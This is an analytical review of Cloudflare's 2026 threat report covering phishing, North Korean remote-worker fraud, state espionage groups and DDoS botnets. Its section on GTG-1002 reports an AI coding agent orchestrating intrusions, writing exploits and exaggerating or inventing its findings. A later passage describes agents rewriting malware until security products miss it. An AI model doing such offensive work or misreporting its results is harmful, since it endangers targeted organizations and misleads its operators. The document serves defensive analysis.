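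More fluent phishing emails have not visibly led to more breaches. The share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed in several years. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may help less experienced groups write reasonably well in the victim's language without making their emails more successful. However, a steady share could hide a rise in the number of breaches, and Verizon's data leaves out fraud against private individuals, where better writing may matter more.

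The effect may be weak because writing phishing messages already took little effort. An attacker can send one message to any number of people, and can avoid most grammar mistakes by copying a real company's email. Few employees fall for phishing in any case, with a median click rate of 1.4% in tests that companies run on their own staff. Those results don't separate AI-written messages from others. An experiment that sent both kinds to similar groups of employees and recorded how many gave up their passwords would be much better evidence of what AI adds.

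Live conversation is a more promising use of AI for criminals because it otherwise takes a person's time for every victim. In one common attack that Verizon describes, the attacker signs an employee up for large amounts of spam, then poses as IT staff on Microsoft Teams, offers to help and asks for access to the employee's computer. A model that could hold the conversation would save attackers far more time per target than one that only wrote the opening message.

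Two of Cloudflare's forecasts depend on this change: that attackers will hijack thousands of email conversations at once, and that chatbots will run investment scams. These scams are known as "pig butchering", after the fattening of a pig before slaughter.

In the scams Cloudflare describes, the scammer sends a text that seems meant for someone else, apologizes and starts chatting. Over weeks or months, the scammer builds trust and shares photos of expensive watches and other luxuries, then moves the conversation to a private messaging app. The victim eventually puts money into a fake cryptocurrency exchange that shows large gains. Victims who try to withdraw their money are told they must first pay "fees" or "taxes". A chatbot could take over the conversation, but the scammer would still need the fake exchange and a way to launder the money.

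Both forecasts are plausible, but Cloudflare's evidence for them comes from scams it doesn't attribute to AI. Its main example of a hijacked conversation is a single attempt to steal $5.5 million. Thousands of simultaneous hijackings would match or exceed the number of attempted payment frauds its analysts identified in all of 2025. Verizon also reports that the FBI received about as many complaints about business email compromise in 2024 as in each of the two previous years, so AI had not multiplied the reported cases by then.

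Verizon's newer data can't test the forecasts, because it ends in October 2025 and leaves out scams against individuals. Counting complaints from 2026 would help, but an increase could have other causes. Scammers' chat records or an AI company's logs would show more directly whether a model was conducting the conversations.

### Passkeys, session checks and email filters

Cloudflare recommends that companies replace one-time codes with passkeys. A passkey is a pair of linked digital keys. The website stores one, and the user's device or password manager keeps the other secret. At login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret key. The browser allows this only on the website for which the user created the passkey, so a fake login page at another address can't get a signature that the real site would accept. This defeats the relay method that RaccoonO365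 used, as well as credential stuffing, because there is no password to reuse.

A passkey protects the login but not the session that follows, so an infostealer can still copy the session token once the user is logged in. Cloudflare gives this kind of theft as its reason for recommending passkeys, although they do little to prevent it. Passkeys also help less if the website still accepts a password, or if a help desk will reset an account for a persuasive caller.

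Session checks deal with stolen tokens more directly. Cloudflare advises companies to cancel a session as soon as something looks wrong, such as a user appearing in two distant countries within an hour. This should catch careless thieves, but others can route their traffic through a home internet connection near the victim. Cloudflare's report describes phishing services and botnets that use such connections. Strict location checks would also interrupt employees who travel or use a VPN. A stronger method is to tie each session to a secret key that can't leave the user's device, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. Shorter sessions also help, but users have to log in more often.

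Infections on personal computers are a particular problem because employers often can't see them. In Verizon's 2025 edition, employers didn't manage 46% of the infected computers that held company logins. A company can reduce this risk by allowing only managed devices to access its important systems.

Cloudflare makes a weaker case for AI email filters. The company argues that phishing services vary their messages too quickly for older filters, and recommends "AI-first" email security, which it sells. A model that uses the whole message and the usual relationship between sender and recipient could plausibly catch forgeries that a fixed rule misses. But the report doesn't give figures for how many attacks such a filter catches or how many legitimate messages it blocks. A filter that wrongly blocked one message in a thousand would make 450,000 mistakes across the 450 million messages Cloudflare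 screened.

Cloudflare's best example also supports the use of human judgement. Cloudflare says automated systems tend to treat a hijacked conversation as ordinary business, and it credits manual intervention and expert analysis with stopping the $5.5 million theft. Email filters also can't stop phone calls or Teams messages. In Verizon's 2026 data, 41% of breaches through social engineering (manipulating people) involved a channel other than email. Simulated attacks by phone and text message had a median success rate of about 2%, compared with 1.4% by email, though the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

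A phone call may prevent payment fraud better than any filter. Before paying an invoice with new bank details, an employee calls the supplier on a number the company already had. This check doesn't depend on spotting anything odd in the email, so it works equally well whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

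## State espionage and North Korea's hidden employees

Thousands of North Korean operatives apply for remote jobs under false identities. Those who are hired get company logins without having to steal them, do the work and hand most of their pay to the government. The scheme is the clearest case of a state using AI in Cloudflare's 2026 report. But it also depends on forgers, stand-ins for interviews and Americans who keep laptops running at home, so it is less automated than Cloudflare's emphasis on deepfakes suggests.

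### How the job scheme works

The worker first needs an identity. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold North Korean workers the stolen identities of US citizens, which they used to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes other workers renting identities by paying Americans for professional networking accounts with years of genuine activity.

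AI can help these workers get hired. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists AI-generated résumés and deepfake video in interviews among their methods. Workers can also use a language model to answer interview questions. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, which draws on video evidence, found that operatives sometimes repeated AI-generated answers word for word.

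The new employer then ships a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there, whom investigators call a facilitator, keeps it switched on and connected, often alongside other companies' laptops in a so-called laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad through remote-desktop software or a small device that plugs into it and relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The employer sees the laptop connecting from an American home. Fortune (2025) describes how one American, Chapman, took in laptops, installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms for the workers.

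The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85% to 90% of the revenue these workers generate. It also says that they almost always take data, because most of them must record their screens to account for their day. Some also extort their employers.

### How large the scheme is

Cloudflare puts the revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars without giving a source. Hyde (2026), in *FBI*, cites a Treasury Department figure of nearly $800 million for 2024. Verizon's breach report puts the number of stolen identities at roughly 15,000. That works out to about $53,000 per identity, a believable year's pay for remote work, though the figures come from different sources and one worker may use several identities, many of which never lead to a job.

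Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the scheme. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran laptop farms for workers who used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Their operation brought in more than $5 million over several years, or around $50,000 per company. That total is well under 1% of the Treasury's figure for a single year.

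Such cases have become common. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince were the seventh and eighth people sentenced in five months for running laptop farms. Each received 18 months in prison. In October 2026 US authorities raided farms that had helped send $3 million to North Korea. The victims included companies in health care, retail and manufacturing (Woollacott, 2026, *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*). The FBI says the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in any one raid.

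North Korea's hidden employees no longer work only in software. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes several incidents at organizations the security company protects. The five suspected workers Huntress investigated in 2026 had jobs in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). An employer that checks only its remote programmers could therefore miss such workers in other roles.

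### How many of the workers use deepfakes?

There seems to be no public count of cases in which a worker used a live deepfake, software that replaces the applicant's face during the call. Biometric Update reports that the security company ESET found North Korean workers doing this and altering profile photos with AI. Cloudflare mentions small flaws in video data that are "consistent with real-time deepfake rendering", but it doesn't say how many interviews contained them. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the investigations firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used a US laptop farm and AI in interviews. These reports show that some workers use live deepfakes, but not that the practice is common.

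There is better evidence that the workers use human stand-ins. The FBI reports that they pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities, and supply fingerprints and urine samples. Its list of warning signs for employers doesn't mention deepfakes.

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) gives an unusually close view of one cell, whose Slack workspaces McKenzie joined under a false pretext. The cell recruited a woman called Jasmine as a "caller", to attend interviews and client meetings because of her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been interviewed. Within days she had a false persona and a meeting with a client's chief executive, while other operatives did the technical work. McKenzie believes a US staffing agency was a front for the cell.

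Some of the forgeries are crude. In one of Huntress's cases, two employees of the same company submitted photos of Chinese identity cards, supposedly their own. Both photos showed the same damage on the back because they were of the same card. Huntress also found that the suspects' accounts were busiest at midnight UTC, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang. That is weaker evidence, since the case began with a suspicious partner in Australia, and midnight UTC is mid-morning in Sydney too.

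The labour needed for each job limits how far the scheme can grow. Each job requires a laptop, a home to keep it in, someone to appear in meetings and someone to do the work. According to the FBI, North Koreans increasingly hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do that work for a fraction of the salary. They also pay freelancers to fill in as many job applications as possible by hand. If AI had made applying nearly effortless, they would have little reason to pay for this. So the scheme is industrial mainly in the older sense of dividing work among specialists, though AI makes some of the steps easier.

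That could change as AI agents get better at doing the jobs themselves. One operative could then hold many more positions, although each position would still need a laptop and a plausible employee. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning about the workers (The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026)). The warning mentions "the integration of AI" as one of their increasingly sophisticated methods (IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint alert* (2026)).

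### Deepfake executives on video calls

North Korea also uses deepfakes to break into companies from outside. Cloudflare says PutridSlug, a group better known as BlueNoroff, impersonated company executives on Zoom calls with fake video and audio. Employees who believed they were talking to their bosses downloaded malicious files. The group mainly targets cryptocurrency and financial technology firms.

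After a successful call, the group could use a programmer's computer to alter a smart contract, a program that moves cryptocurrency automatically, before the company put it into use. Cloudflare says the group stole millions of dollars this way. Deepfakes seem better suited to these calls than to the job scheme, because a fake executive needs to be convincing for only a few minutes, while a fake employee may have to keep up the same face for months. But Cloudflare doesn't name a victim, give a date, say how many calls succeeded, or connect any particular theft to a deepfake.

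PutridSlug also uses a simpler method that works without AI. It sends job candidates a coding test with hidden malicious code that runs on their computers.

### AI in the twelve state profiles

Cloudflare profiles twelve state-backed groups, three from each of four countries. Only one profile gives a concrete example of AI use.

| Country | Group and a common name | Main methods in the profile | AI use in the profile |
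|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | NastyShrew (Gamaredon) | Constant phishing of Ukrainian targets | None |
| Russia | StainedShrew (Void Blizzard) | Phishing around diplomatic events, fake software portals | None |
| Russia | RottenShrew (UNC4221) | Taking over Ukrainian soldiers' Signal accounts, tracking their location | None |
| China | ClumsyToad (Mustang Panda) | Phishing, a USB worm that runs only in Thailand | None |
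| China | PunyToad (UNC5221) | Breaking into network equipment | None |
| China | FrumpyToad (APT41) | Sending commands through Google Calendar | None |
| North Korea | PutridSlug (BlueNoroff) | Fake executives, booby-trapped coding tests | Deepfake video and sound |
| North Korea | PatheticSlug (Kimsuky) | Posing as journalists, malicious browser extensions | "AI integration" listed, no example |
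| North Korea | FoolishSlug (Andariel) | Ransomware combined with spying | None |
| Iran | MuddyKrill (MuddyWater) | Phishing from hijacked government accounts, hijacked cameras | None |
| Iran | ConvolutedKrill (APT34) | Phishing from hijacked government accounts | None |
| Iran | CrustyKrill (Smoke Sandstorm) | Fake jobs and meeting pages | None |

Cloudflare introduces its profiles of three North Korean groups by claiming that all three "have industrialized the use of generative AI, deepfakes" and impersonation of experts. The profiles don't support that claim for FoolishSlug and barely support it for PatheticSlug.

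Several of the other groups do well with simple methods and human labour. MuddyKrill used Israeli security cameras during the missile exchanges of June 2025 to see what the missiles had hit. CrustyKrill has a live operator talk to victims on fake meeting pages and intercept their login codes. Cloudflare says StainedShrew's methods are not especially sophisticated and don't need to be. These cases support Cloudflare's argument that effectiveness matters more than elegance, but not its argument that AI is driving the change.

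Cloudflare sees mostly traffic and infrastructure, so a group whose profile doesn't mention AI may still use it. According to HotHardware, Google's May 2026 threat report described FoolishSlug, under the name APT45, using AI to analyse known software flaws and test exploits. The same report linked Chinese groups to AI-assisted research on flaws (Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*).

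The profiles also contain at least one serious mix-up. Cloudflare says that Thai and US authorities arrested several members of NastyShrew in Thailand in 2025, but one of the two news stories it cites is about an alleged member of Void Blizzard, a different group that Cloudflare calls StainedShrew.

### Commands hidden in a calendar

FrumpyToad's use of Google Calendar is a good example of Cloudflare's first key finding, that attackers hide inside ordinary cloud services. Defenders can normally block a command-and-control server once they know its address. From October 2024 to mid-2025, FrumpyToad used a calendar instead. As Cloudflare describes it:

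1. A phishing email led the victim to a malicious file on a hacked government website.
2. The malware on the victim's computer regularly checked a Google calendar for events on 30 and 31 July 2023.
3. The operators wrote encrypted commands into the descriptions of those events, and the malware carried them out.
4. The malware put stolen data into the description of an event on 30 May 2023, where the operators could collect it.

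The infected computer exchanged data only with Google, which few companies can block without disrupting their work. Defenders can still look for a computer that contacts the calendar service unusually often, or for a program that connects to it without needing to.

Other groups use the same idea in simpler ways. NastyShrew posts the current address of its command server on public text-sharing sites, so it can move the server within minutes without updating its malware. PatheticSlug keeps malware on Google Drive and Dropbox and sends it commands through GitHub. Criminals who break into a company's cloud account can also start hundreds of powerful machines to mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense.

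These methods cut the attacker's fixed costs because a trusted service provides the server and its good reputation for little or nothing. None of them requires a language model. Cloudflare's blog post exaggerates in calling such infrastructure "nearly untraceable". In 2025 the company closed more than 20 Cloudflare accounts that ClumsyToad was using, blocked over 400 domains and shut down 87 other assets, including programs that ran on Cloudflare's cloud. Cloudflare is more accurate in the threat report, where it concludes that an attacker's dependence on a legitimate provider gives defenders a single point at which to stop the attack, although this only works if the provider notices the attacker.

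### Preparing for disruption, or ordinary spying?

Cloudflare's second key finding is that the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Linen Typhoon are pre-positioning themselves in North America. As evidence, it cites breaches of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, the theft of email from the US House of Representatives, and attacks in July 2025 on Microsoft SharePoint, a program organizations use to store and share documents.

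Cloudflare interprets these breaches in two ways. In the key findings, it sees a deliberate shift towards preparing for disruption "over immediate espionage". Fifteen pages later, it calls the same operations "an expansion of traditional espionage" that collects intelligence and keeps access for later use.

The main reason to suspect disruption is that the access makes it possible. Anyone who controls a phone company's core equipment could cut off its customers in a crisis, and long-term hidden access would make that easier. There is also a precedent in Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group described in Cloudflare's report, which hides in energy, water and transport networks. A water company holds few secrets of interest to a foreign government, so sabotage is a more natural explanation there than spying.

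But phone networks and congressional email are obvious targets for spies. Cloudflare writes in its entry on Salt Typhoon that the group breaks into telecom equipment "to intercept vast amounts of data at the source". Spies want long-term access too, so persistence doesn't favour either explanation. Cloudflare doesn't report that Salt Typhoon or Linen Typhoon interrupted a service, planted destructive code or studied how to shut a network down, any of which would be much stronger evidence of planned disruption.

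The report's evidence therefore fits ordinary spying better for these two groups, though they could later use the same access for disruption. Naming Volt Typhoon would have strengthened Cloudflare's finding. The report does not fully profile either of the two groups, and it lists Salt Typhoon among the main threats to Asia and the Pacific but not to the Americas, where the key finding places it.

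End-to-end encryption of calls and messages limits what a spy can learn from a phone network, but it doesn't help if someone switches the network off, so an organization also needs a second way to communicate. In both cases, the phone company has to find and remove the intruders.

Cloudflare says the group PunyToad stayed inside the systems of F5, a maker of network equipment, for over a year. The group stole source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public, which could help it break into the systems of F5's customers.

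### The AI-run campaign that Cloudflare left out

Cloudflare's report doesn't mention a much stronger example of AI in state espionage that had been public for about four months. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the coding assistant Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found and notified victims.

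The operators built a system in which Claude divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to other copies of itself. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. They also kept notes so that the work could continue days later. Most of the tools were free security-testing programs, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model.

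People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from research to attack, using stolen passwords to go deeper, and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, the agent spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, against five to 20 minutes for the operator. Even if the agent took the shortest of these times and the operator the longest, the operator's share in both examples would be only:

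10 / (60 + 10) = 20 / (120 + 20) ≈ 14%

These figures measure how the work was divided, not how much each part mattered. A person who picks a target in a minute may affect the outcome more than an agent that scans networks for an hour. Anthropic bases its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to the model, so the estimate would leave out planning done elsewhere and some of the time the group spent building the system.

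Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins among the campaign's 30 or so targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported having passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the time it saved them.

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. It doesn't name the victims or explain how the company identified the Chinese state as the sponsor. It also lacks technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could search for in their own records. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making its claim without evidence. The ministry would probably deny the charge in any case,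 but MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods, is also more cautious than Anthropic and calls the group "likely" linked to China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it argues that the campaign shows why defenders need models like Claude.

The evidence that AI did the work is still far better than in the GRUB1 case, because Anthropic could see what the operators asked its model to do. But GTG-1002 doesn't show that unskilled people can now carry out major attacks. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and says only that less experienced groups can "potentially" do the same.

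### State-linked cases from 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had found similar systems in use by every type of attacker it investigated. Two of its cases involve espionage.

The first is a Russian operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. They also got into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to offer malware to guests. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

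GTG-20006's most important use of AI was keeping its malware hidden. Security products recognize malware by features that researchers have seen before, so attackers eventually have to rewrite it. The group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its programs. The agents changed, rebuilt and retested any detected program until nothing detected it. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden from attackers to defenders, "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how much longer the malware survived. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, which gives that part of the account some outside support.

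The second case, GTG-10007, is a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. They targeted about 50 organizations and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Their agents searched around the clock for flaws in the software of security products and network equipment, and one search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another 13 agents collected public material, including documents from US military and government websites.

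CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the exploit work to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. They had some skill, though they may have been inexperienced by the standards of a state agency. Anthropic doesn't establish that the group worked for the Chinese government, although the information the group collected matched the state's interests.

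These cases support a narrower version of Cloudflare's argument. AI let small teams with some training do work that used to take many specialists, and it helped an established spy service adapt faster. Both happened mostly after the period Cloudflare's report covers.

### Identity checks and location locks

Cloudflare recommends that companies hiring remote workers run biometric checks in all video interviews and issue laptops that work only in the employee's location. Both measures would stop some fraud, but the job scheme already exploits a gap in each.

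A biometric check compares the applicant's face with an identity document and tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. It should catch many face swaps and many workers who use stolen passports. It doesn't catch an American who has rented out their identity and takes the check themselves. The FBI says the workers are turning to paid helpers partly because employers have become better at detecting them, so stricter checks may lead more workers to hire stand-ins.

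The employer can make this harder by repeating the check at unannounced times after hiring and comparing the person in daily meetings with the one in the interview. A stand-in would then have to stay available for as long as the job lasts. Meeting candidates in person also makes it harder, and the joint alert of July 2026 lists it as an example of stronger verification. But Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake callers, notes that the alert also warns of stand-ins who may appear in person.

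Tying a laptop to a location is a weaker defence against laptop farms, though Cloudflare recommends it for this. The laptop on a farm is where the employer expects it to be, while the worker is in another country. A location lock would stop a facilitator from forwarding the laptop abroad, and might expose a worker who asks the company to send it to an unexpected address.

It makes more sense to look for signs that someone is controlling the laptop remotely. A company can block unapproved remote-desktop programs and check which devices employees plug in. IntelFusions reports that Huntress found signs of remote control in the laptops' records of USB devices. Elsewhere in its report, Cloudflare recommends restricting remote-management tools, which is better advice than the location lock. But a relay device can imitate an ordinary keyboard and screen, so checking devices can also miss remote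 control.

The FBI advises employers to combine many weak signals, an approach it calls "identity in depth", and warns of an unusually high risk of false alarms. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, suppose one in 1,000 is a North Korean worker, and a check catches 90% of these workers but wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. The check would catch nine of the ten workers and flag about 200 honest people. If the company acted only when a second, independent check of the same accuracy agreed, it would catch about eight workers and flag about four honest people. Real signals overlap, though, so they are not fully independent. An employee who travels a lot may log in from odd places at odd hours and use a VPN. Still, the example shows why a single warning sign is a poor reason to reject someone.

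Names and nationalities are especially poor signals. The FBI says lists of suspicious names are unreliable, can exclude qualified applicants, and may hurt the people whose identities the workers stole. Holland & Knight advises employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar jobs and to record objective reasons for concern, such as inconsistent identity data or unauthorized remote-access software.

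Employers can also limit what a fraudulent hire could copy by giving new remote employees access gradually, as the job requires it. A new employee rarely needs all of a company's source code or customer records in the first week. This precaution doesn't require the employer to guess who is genuine.

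## Record traffic floods and the botnets behind them

Cloudflare's strongest data is on DDoS attacks, and it shows enormous growth in 2025. But Cloudflare doesn't document any use of generative AI in these floods. The attacks are industrial because their operators hijack huge numbers of household devices and rent them out cheaply.

### Two ways to overload a target

A network-layer attack fills the target's internet connection or overwhelms the equipment that handles it. The record attacks were mostly UDP floods. UDP lets a computer send data without the recipient first agreeing to receive it, so an attacker can send it to any machine. Discarding the junk data on arrival doesn't help if the connection is full, because real visitors still can't get through.

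Attackers can also multiply their traffic by reflection. They send small requests to public servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Attackers often use DNS servers, which look up domain names.

An HTTP attack instead exhausts the application with web page requests that look much like those of ordinary visitors. If each request makes the server do a lot of work, such as running a complex search, a small amount of traffic can take a site offline. Terabits per second is therefore a poor measure of an HTTP attack's strength, so researchers count requests per second.

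### How Aisuru and Kimwolf gathered their devices

Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and spread through routers, cameras and video recorders. Most devices in a home are harder to reach, because the router blocks connections from outside. Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, got around this barrier through residential proxies. These services sell the use of home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from someone's house. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* explains how the security firm saw Kimwolf spread:

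1. A household connects a cheap Android TV box, often with proxy software already on it.
2. Kimwolf's operators send a request through the proxy service to that box.
3. The request is addressed to the box itself or to another device in the home, instead of to a website. The proxy service should refuse it, but many services didn't.
4. If the device has a developers' debugging tool running without a password, the operators use it to install Kimwolf.

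Kimwolf mainly exploited the proxy provider IPIDEA, and 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's network were open in this way. Synthient warned 11 providers on 17 December 2025, and IPIDEA fixed the vulnerability on 28 December. By then Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices. About two-thirds of them were Android TV boxes, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026).

The operators then sold proxy access through the infected boxes, for as little as $1,400 a month with unlimited traffic. This trade also makes the botnet harder to block. Home connections change address, so Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week, or six for every device. A list of hostile addresses soon goes out of date and may block innocent households.

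The changing addresses also make botnets hard to count. Cloudflare's threat report estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together include 1 to 4 million devices. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) had given the same range for Aisuru alone in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), published in December, put Aisuru at about 500,000 devices. US prosecutors later counted just over three million devices in four botnets, including these two, so the top of Cloudflare's range looks too high.

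Even the lower estimates are enough to explain the record flood of 31.4 Tbps. If a million devices took part, each would have to send:

31.4 Tbps / 1,000,000 ≈ 31 megabits per second (Mbps)

Many home connections can manage that. With three million devices, about 10 Mbps each would do.

Yoachimik and Pacheco report that distributors rent out "chunks" of the Aisuru botnet for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so customers don't have to build their own.

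### One flood or millions of attacks?

Cloudflare's counts for the two years are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks | 11.4 million | 34.4 million |
| HTTP attacks | 9.9 million | 12.7 million |
| All DDoS attacks | 21.3 million | 47.1 million |
| Largest attack | 5.6 Tbps | 31.4 Tbps |

The 2025 total works out to 5,376 attacks an hour. But one campaign accounts for a large part of the increase. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* says that about 13.5 million of the network-layer attacks belonged to an 18-day campaign early in the year, against Cloudflare itself and customers of one of its products. Without that campaign, network-layer attacks would have risen by 83% instead of tripling:

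(34.4 − 13.5) / 11.4 ≈ 1.83

Without the campaign, the total would still have grown fast, but by 58% instead of 121%. The annual threat report gives only the larger figures and doesn't mention the campaign. Cloudflare discovered the campaign only while preparing its statistics, and presents that late discovery as proof of how well its defences work. The late discovery also shows that millions of counted attacks can pass without anyone at Cloudflare noticing.

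Cloudflare doesn't explain in its threat report how it separates one attack from the next. A botnet can switch methods, pause for a minute or spread its traffic over a range of addresses, and each change might add to the count. In December 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf attacked Cloudflare and its customers in a campaign that Cloudflare named "The Night Before Christmas". Cloudflare counted 902 attacks in that campaign, though the whole campaign could reasonably count as one.

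Court documents instead count the commands that botnet operators issued. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists more than 200,000 attack commands from the Aisuru botnet, 90,000 from JackSkid, 25,000 from Kimwolf and 1,000 from Mossad. The total, about 316,000, is less than 1% of the attacks Cloudflare counted in 2025 alone. The two counts cover different periods and targets, and one command may produce many counted attacks. Still, either the most powerful botnets launched only a tiny share of all attacks, or Cloudflare's count is far higher than the number of decisions to attack.

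Other companies' totals differ too. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout, which also sells DDoS protection, recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare counted 23.2 million at the network layer alone. Cloudflare's numbers are therefore more useful for following a trend than for estimating the total number of attacks.

Peak size is easier to define, and it clearly grew. Cloudflare lists 19 world records set in 2025, 14 of them in August and September, so the list mostly reflects Aisuru's growth over a few weeks. Some of the record attacks may have been tests of the botnet, since Cloudflare said in its December brief that many of Aisuru's attacks on telecom companies were.

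### The record and the typical attack

In its key findings, Cloudflare says that botnets have established a "record-breaking 31.4 Tbps baseline", and it uses "baseline" again in its recommendations. The figure comes from a 35-second flood, the largest that any company had disclosed, so it does not represent a normal level of attack. The report's DDoS chapter is more careful, forecasting that attacks of several terabits per second will probably become the baseline for "targeted campaigns".

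Such attacks are rare, according to Cloudflare's own figures. In the first half of 2026, 96.6% of network-layer attacks stayed under 500 Mbps, less than a sixty-thousandth of the record, and only 935, or about one in 25,000, exceeded 1 Tbps (Cloudflare, 2026). In the third quarter, 251 exceeded 1 Tbps, or about one in 73,000 (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare's wording still encouraged headlines such as *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is already the norm") (Antipov, 2026).

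A typical attack can still do harm. Cloudflare estimates that 100 Mbps is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline. A flood about 1/300,000 the size of the record could therefore take down a small online shop. Far smaller floods than the 31.4 Tbps record also exceed most organizations' capacity, as Cloudflare rightly says the record does, and they cost much less to launch.

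Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports describes a larger flood than the one in November 2025, but the number of attacks kept rising. Cloudflare counted 41.4 million network-layer attacks in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. No 2026 figure is comparable to the headline total of 47.1 million attacks, because Cloudflare now reports hostile HTTP requests instead of HTTP attacks.

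### What the police operations changed

On 19 March 2026, about two weeks after Cloudflare published its threat report, US authorities seized domains and servers that controlled the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators at the same time. Any immediate effect on the largest floods should appear in the second-quarter data.

| 2026 | Network-layer attacks over 1 Tbps |
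|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Instead, the number rose sixfold. Cloudflare suggests that the fall in the third quarter "possibly" reflects the operation, but seizing a botnet's control servers should reduce attacks immediately, not three months later. Even after the fall, there were almost twice as many of these attacks as in the quarter before the seizures took hold.

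The operation may still have helped, since the second quarter could have been worse without it. Quarterly totals can't show whether it did. Cloudflare can link many attacks to particular botnets, so daily attack counts for each of the four around 19 March would be a much better test.

Seizing the servers can have a weak effect partly because it leaves the devices as vulnerable as before. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices. When one botnet loses its devices, its rivals can take them. By the third quarter, Cloudflare was naming new variants such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot.

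Kimwolf's developers had also prepared for takedowns. In February 2026, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version with a function the developers had added after defenders targeted its control servers in December. The developers had also removed the parts that searched for and broke into new devices, according to CyberInsider. Unit 42 thinks separate tools now do that work, which would be a further division of labour.

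Police in 21 countries also targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services in Operation PowerOFF, which took down 53 domains and led to four arrests. Cloudflare thinks the operation may explain why attack traffic declined after a peak in April. But in the third quarter Cloudflare saw a surge in short, small attacks of the kind these services sell, and network-layer attacks reached 18.2 million, three times as many as a year earlier.

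Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported in early September that attacks might be getting fewer but more intense, and credited police with some effect. The title of Cloudflare's third-quarter report, "More swarms, fewer giants", describes the opposite trend. The two accounts may cover different months, and each company sees only the attacks on its own customers.

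### Is AI building botnets or steering attacks?

The record floods don't require AI, though Cloudflare's name for them, "autonomous strikes", may suggest it. A device in a botnet only has to follow an order to send traffic to an address, and ordinary malware has done that for years. Cloudflare's quarterly reports still attribute some attacks to versions of Mirai, a botnet that is almost ten years old.

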